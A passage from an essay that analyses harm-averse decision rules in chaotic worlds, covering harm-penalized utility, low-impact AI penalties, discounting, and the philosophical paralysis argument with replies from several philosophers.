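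Actions that change the distant risk fare worse. A policy that halves the risk for all million people saves 500 lives on average. But about 500 people still die under it, and nearly all of them would have lived under the default, so an agent with w above about 1 rejects it. With w = 10, the agent prefers a policy to doing nothing only if it cuts the risk by at least 91%, even though any cut improves everyone's chances.

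#### A default with random fine detail

Nobody sits perfectly still, but if the model treats each twitch as noise and holds it fixed, the default's harm remains zero because the same twitch occurs on both sides of the comparison. The result changes if the default is a random choice among many exact ways of sitting still, and Richens and colleagues allow random defaults.

Suppose the agent sits still in one of 1,000 equally likely ways. A fresh draw from the default has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it, so the expected harm is 999 × 0.999, or about 998, compared with 999 for opening a window. Sitting still therefore reduces the expected number of harms by only about one. With a million ways of sitting still, the reduction is about a thousandth of a harm.

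The penalty therefore no longer stops the agent from acting, but the verdicts about harm become odder, because a woman who stays in her chair now counts as harming 998 strangers. Definitions that compare probabilities, or that hold only stable facts fixed, assign zero harm in both cases.

### Low-impact AI and shorter horizons

Designers who want an AI to leave the world much as it was face a similar difficulty. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein subtract a penalty from an AI's goal based on how much the world differs from one in which nobody switched the AI on. In a chaotic world, comparing exact histories would give almost any AI a huge penalty. They propose instead describing the world by a long list of coarse features and comparing the probabilities of those features with and without the AI. A comparison of this kind gives the push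 in the doubling example no penalty after twenty steps.

A harm-averse decision-maker could also give less weight to harm further in the future. Richens and colleagues define harm for single actions but say their definitions can extend to sequences of decisions. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, designers commonly multiply a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. The decision-maker could discount harm the same way.

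Suppose that a person in the doubling example faces the danger zone at every step instead of only once. From step 20 onwards, each step adds 0.0099 to the expected harm of a push, so the discounted total from those steps is

0.0099 · γ²⁰ / (1 − γ)

The discounted penalty is 0.012 for γ = 0.9, 0.81 for γ = 0.99 and 9.7 for γ = 0.999. Discounting keeps the penalty small only if the agent cares little about what happens after the first twenty steps. The agent would then neglect slow harms like the buried landmine, as it would under a strict time limit.

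### The paralysis argument

Philosophers have reached the same difficulty by considering duties. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, claim that common moral views tell us to do as little as possible. Their targets are *non-consequentialist* views, on which the rightness of an act depends on more than its results. The argument has these premises:

- Almost everything we do has many unpredictable effects, and together they matter more than the effects we can foresee.
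- The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it.
- The reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons to provide an equal benefit.
- The reasons to provide a benefit are not much stronger, if at all, than the reasons to let one happen.
- We have no more reason to expect an unforeseeable harm, or an unforeseeable benefit, if we act than if we don't.
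- When we don't know what will happen, we should weight each possible outcome by its probability.

A harm-averse decision-maker gives more weight to unforeseen harms they cause than to those they allow, but gives unforeseen benefits about the same weight either way. Over a long future, this difference adds up to outweigh whatever good they foresaw.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare acting to rolling enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, any other roll kills somebody, and whoever rolls gets a dollar. On the views they criticize, nobody should roll. Maximizing the harm-penalized utility also rules out rolling whenever w is above zero and the penalty exceeds the value of the dollar.

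MacAskill and Mogensen's first premise relies mainly on human reproduction. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, and a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes an egg. A different child is born, who eventually causes some car crashes and prevents others. They call chaos theory a red herring, because systems that aren't chaotic can also depend sensitively on small changes, and chaotic systems often keep their large-scale order. They are right that the argument doesn't need chaos, but large-scale order doesn't protect individuals, as the doubling example shows.

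Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, bases the argument directly on the butterfly effect. He supposes that even the most beneficial life most of us could lead would save hundreds or thousands of people but kill far more through its butterfly effects. He concludes that killing is not in itself harder to justify than letting die.

#### Is staying still any safer?

The argument leads to paralysis only if staying still causes less harm than moving about. Nye notes that on some views, harms that result from our breathing or our position would also count against us, but he expects staying still to cause fewer harms.

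Staying still may not avoid much harm in a chaotic system, because a much weaker disturbance takes only slightly longer to have its full effect. A breath therefore changes nearly as much of the future as a walk to the shops. If harms from breathing count, staying still avoids hardly any harm, so harm aversion gives us almost no reason to do it. Harm-penalized utility with a random default also gives almost no reason to stay still.

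If only deliberate acts count as doing harm, a harm-averse decision-maker is again paralysed. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that doing nothing can sometimes be a way of doing harm, as when an earthquake throws you on top of somebody who will suffocate unless you move. They think such cases are unusual, but they are not fully confident that their argument implies that we should stay still.

### Attempts to escape paralysis

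The philosopher James Lenman holds that we should ordinarily disregard consequences that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no fixed level of probability can separate the foreseeable from the unforeseeable. Suppose pressing a button has a chance just below that level of killing one person. If you then learn that it would kill a million people with the same probability, you should clearly reconsider pressing it. The reply works against a fixed threshold, but pressing the button raises people's risk of death, and opening a window doesn't.

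A duty that covered only direct harm, or harm to known victims, would also avoid paralysis. Nye objects with a case in which a dictator will shoot five people unless you either shoot one innocent person or press a button that sends robots to kill four strangers chosen from a database. A duty limited to known victims would favour sending the robots, even though they would kill three more people than you would by shooting. But the robots, too, raise the risk for everyone in the database.

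Charlotte Unruh has defended the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), she develops a new account of harm to assess how strong our reasons are not to harm people in the distant future. She discusses the paralysis argument in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023).

#### Working for the distant future

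MacAskill and Mogensen favour a demanding way out of paralysis, in which we would have to devote our lives to improving the very long-term future, for example by working to prevent human extinction. They say the argument doesn't forbid such work, because its expected benefits last as long as the unpredictable harms.

Under the harm-penalized utility, this escape requires implausibly large benefits. Suppose that n people will live if humanity survives, each with a 0.001 risk of an early death, and that any action changes which of them die early. An effort that raises the chance of survival by ε gains εn lives in expectation but carries a penalty of about 0.001wn. Because n cancels out, the effort beats the default only if ε is greater than about 0.001w, which is a tenth of a percentage point when w = 1. MacAskill and Mogensen cite an estimate that reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage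 point would have enormous value, but that reduction is 100,000 times too small to outweigh the penalty.

The calculation would be more favourable if we left out people who exist only because of the act, since on the comparative account they would not have been better off without it. Harms would then stop accumulating once everyone alive owed their existence to the act, while the benefits of survival continued. MacAskill and Mogensen expect reaching that point to take hundreds or thousands of years, so they don't think leaving these people out defeats the paralysis argument.

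#### Acts that improve everyone's prospects

The reply closest to the probability-based definitions is that driving to the supermarket leaves nobody worse off in expectation and makes the driver better off, so nobody has grounds for complaint. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian if stopping would kill a greater number of patients on board. Buying it still seems wrong, even though everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient and the ambulance therefore improves everyone's prospects.

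The ambulance case shows that better prospects for everybody don't always justify an act, but it differs from the window case. At some point the ambulance approaches a particular pedestrian, and its software raises her risk from almost nothing to near certainty, as the town chose in advance. Opening the window leads to no such moment. By the time anybody can tell that the man in Galway is in danger, closing the window would no longer make him safer.

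A contributor to the forum discussion *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* suggests that the duty not to do harm relies on a narrower sense of causing an outcome, which involves making it more likely. Your mother's marriage to your father caused your birth in this sense, but her schoolteacher didn't. If we apply this test at each decision, including those the town leaves to the software, it forbids running over the pedestrian but allows the woman to open her window.
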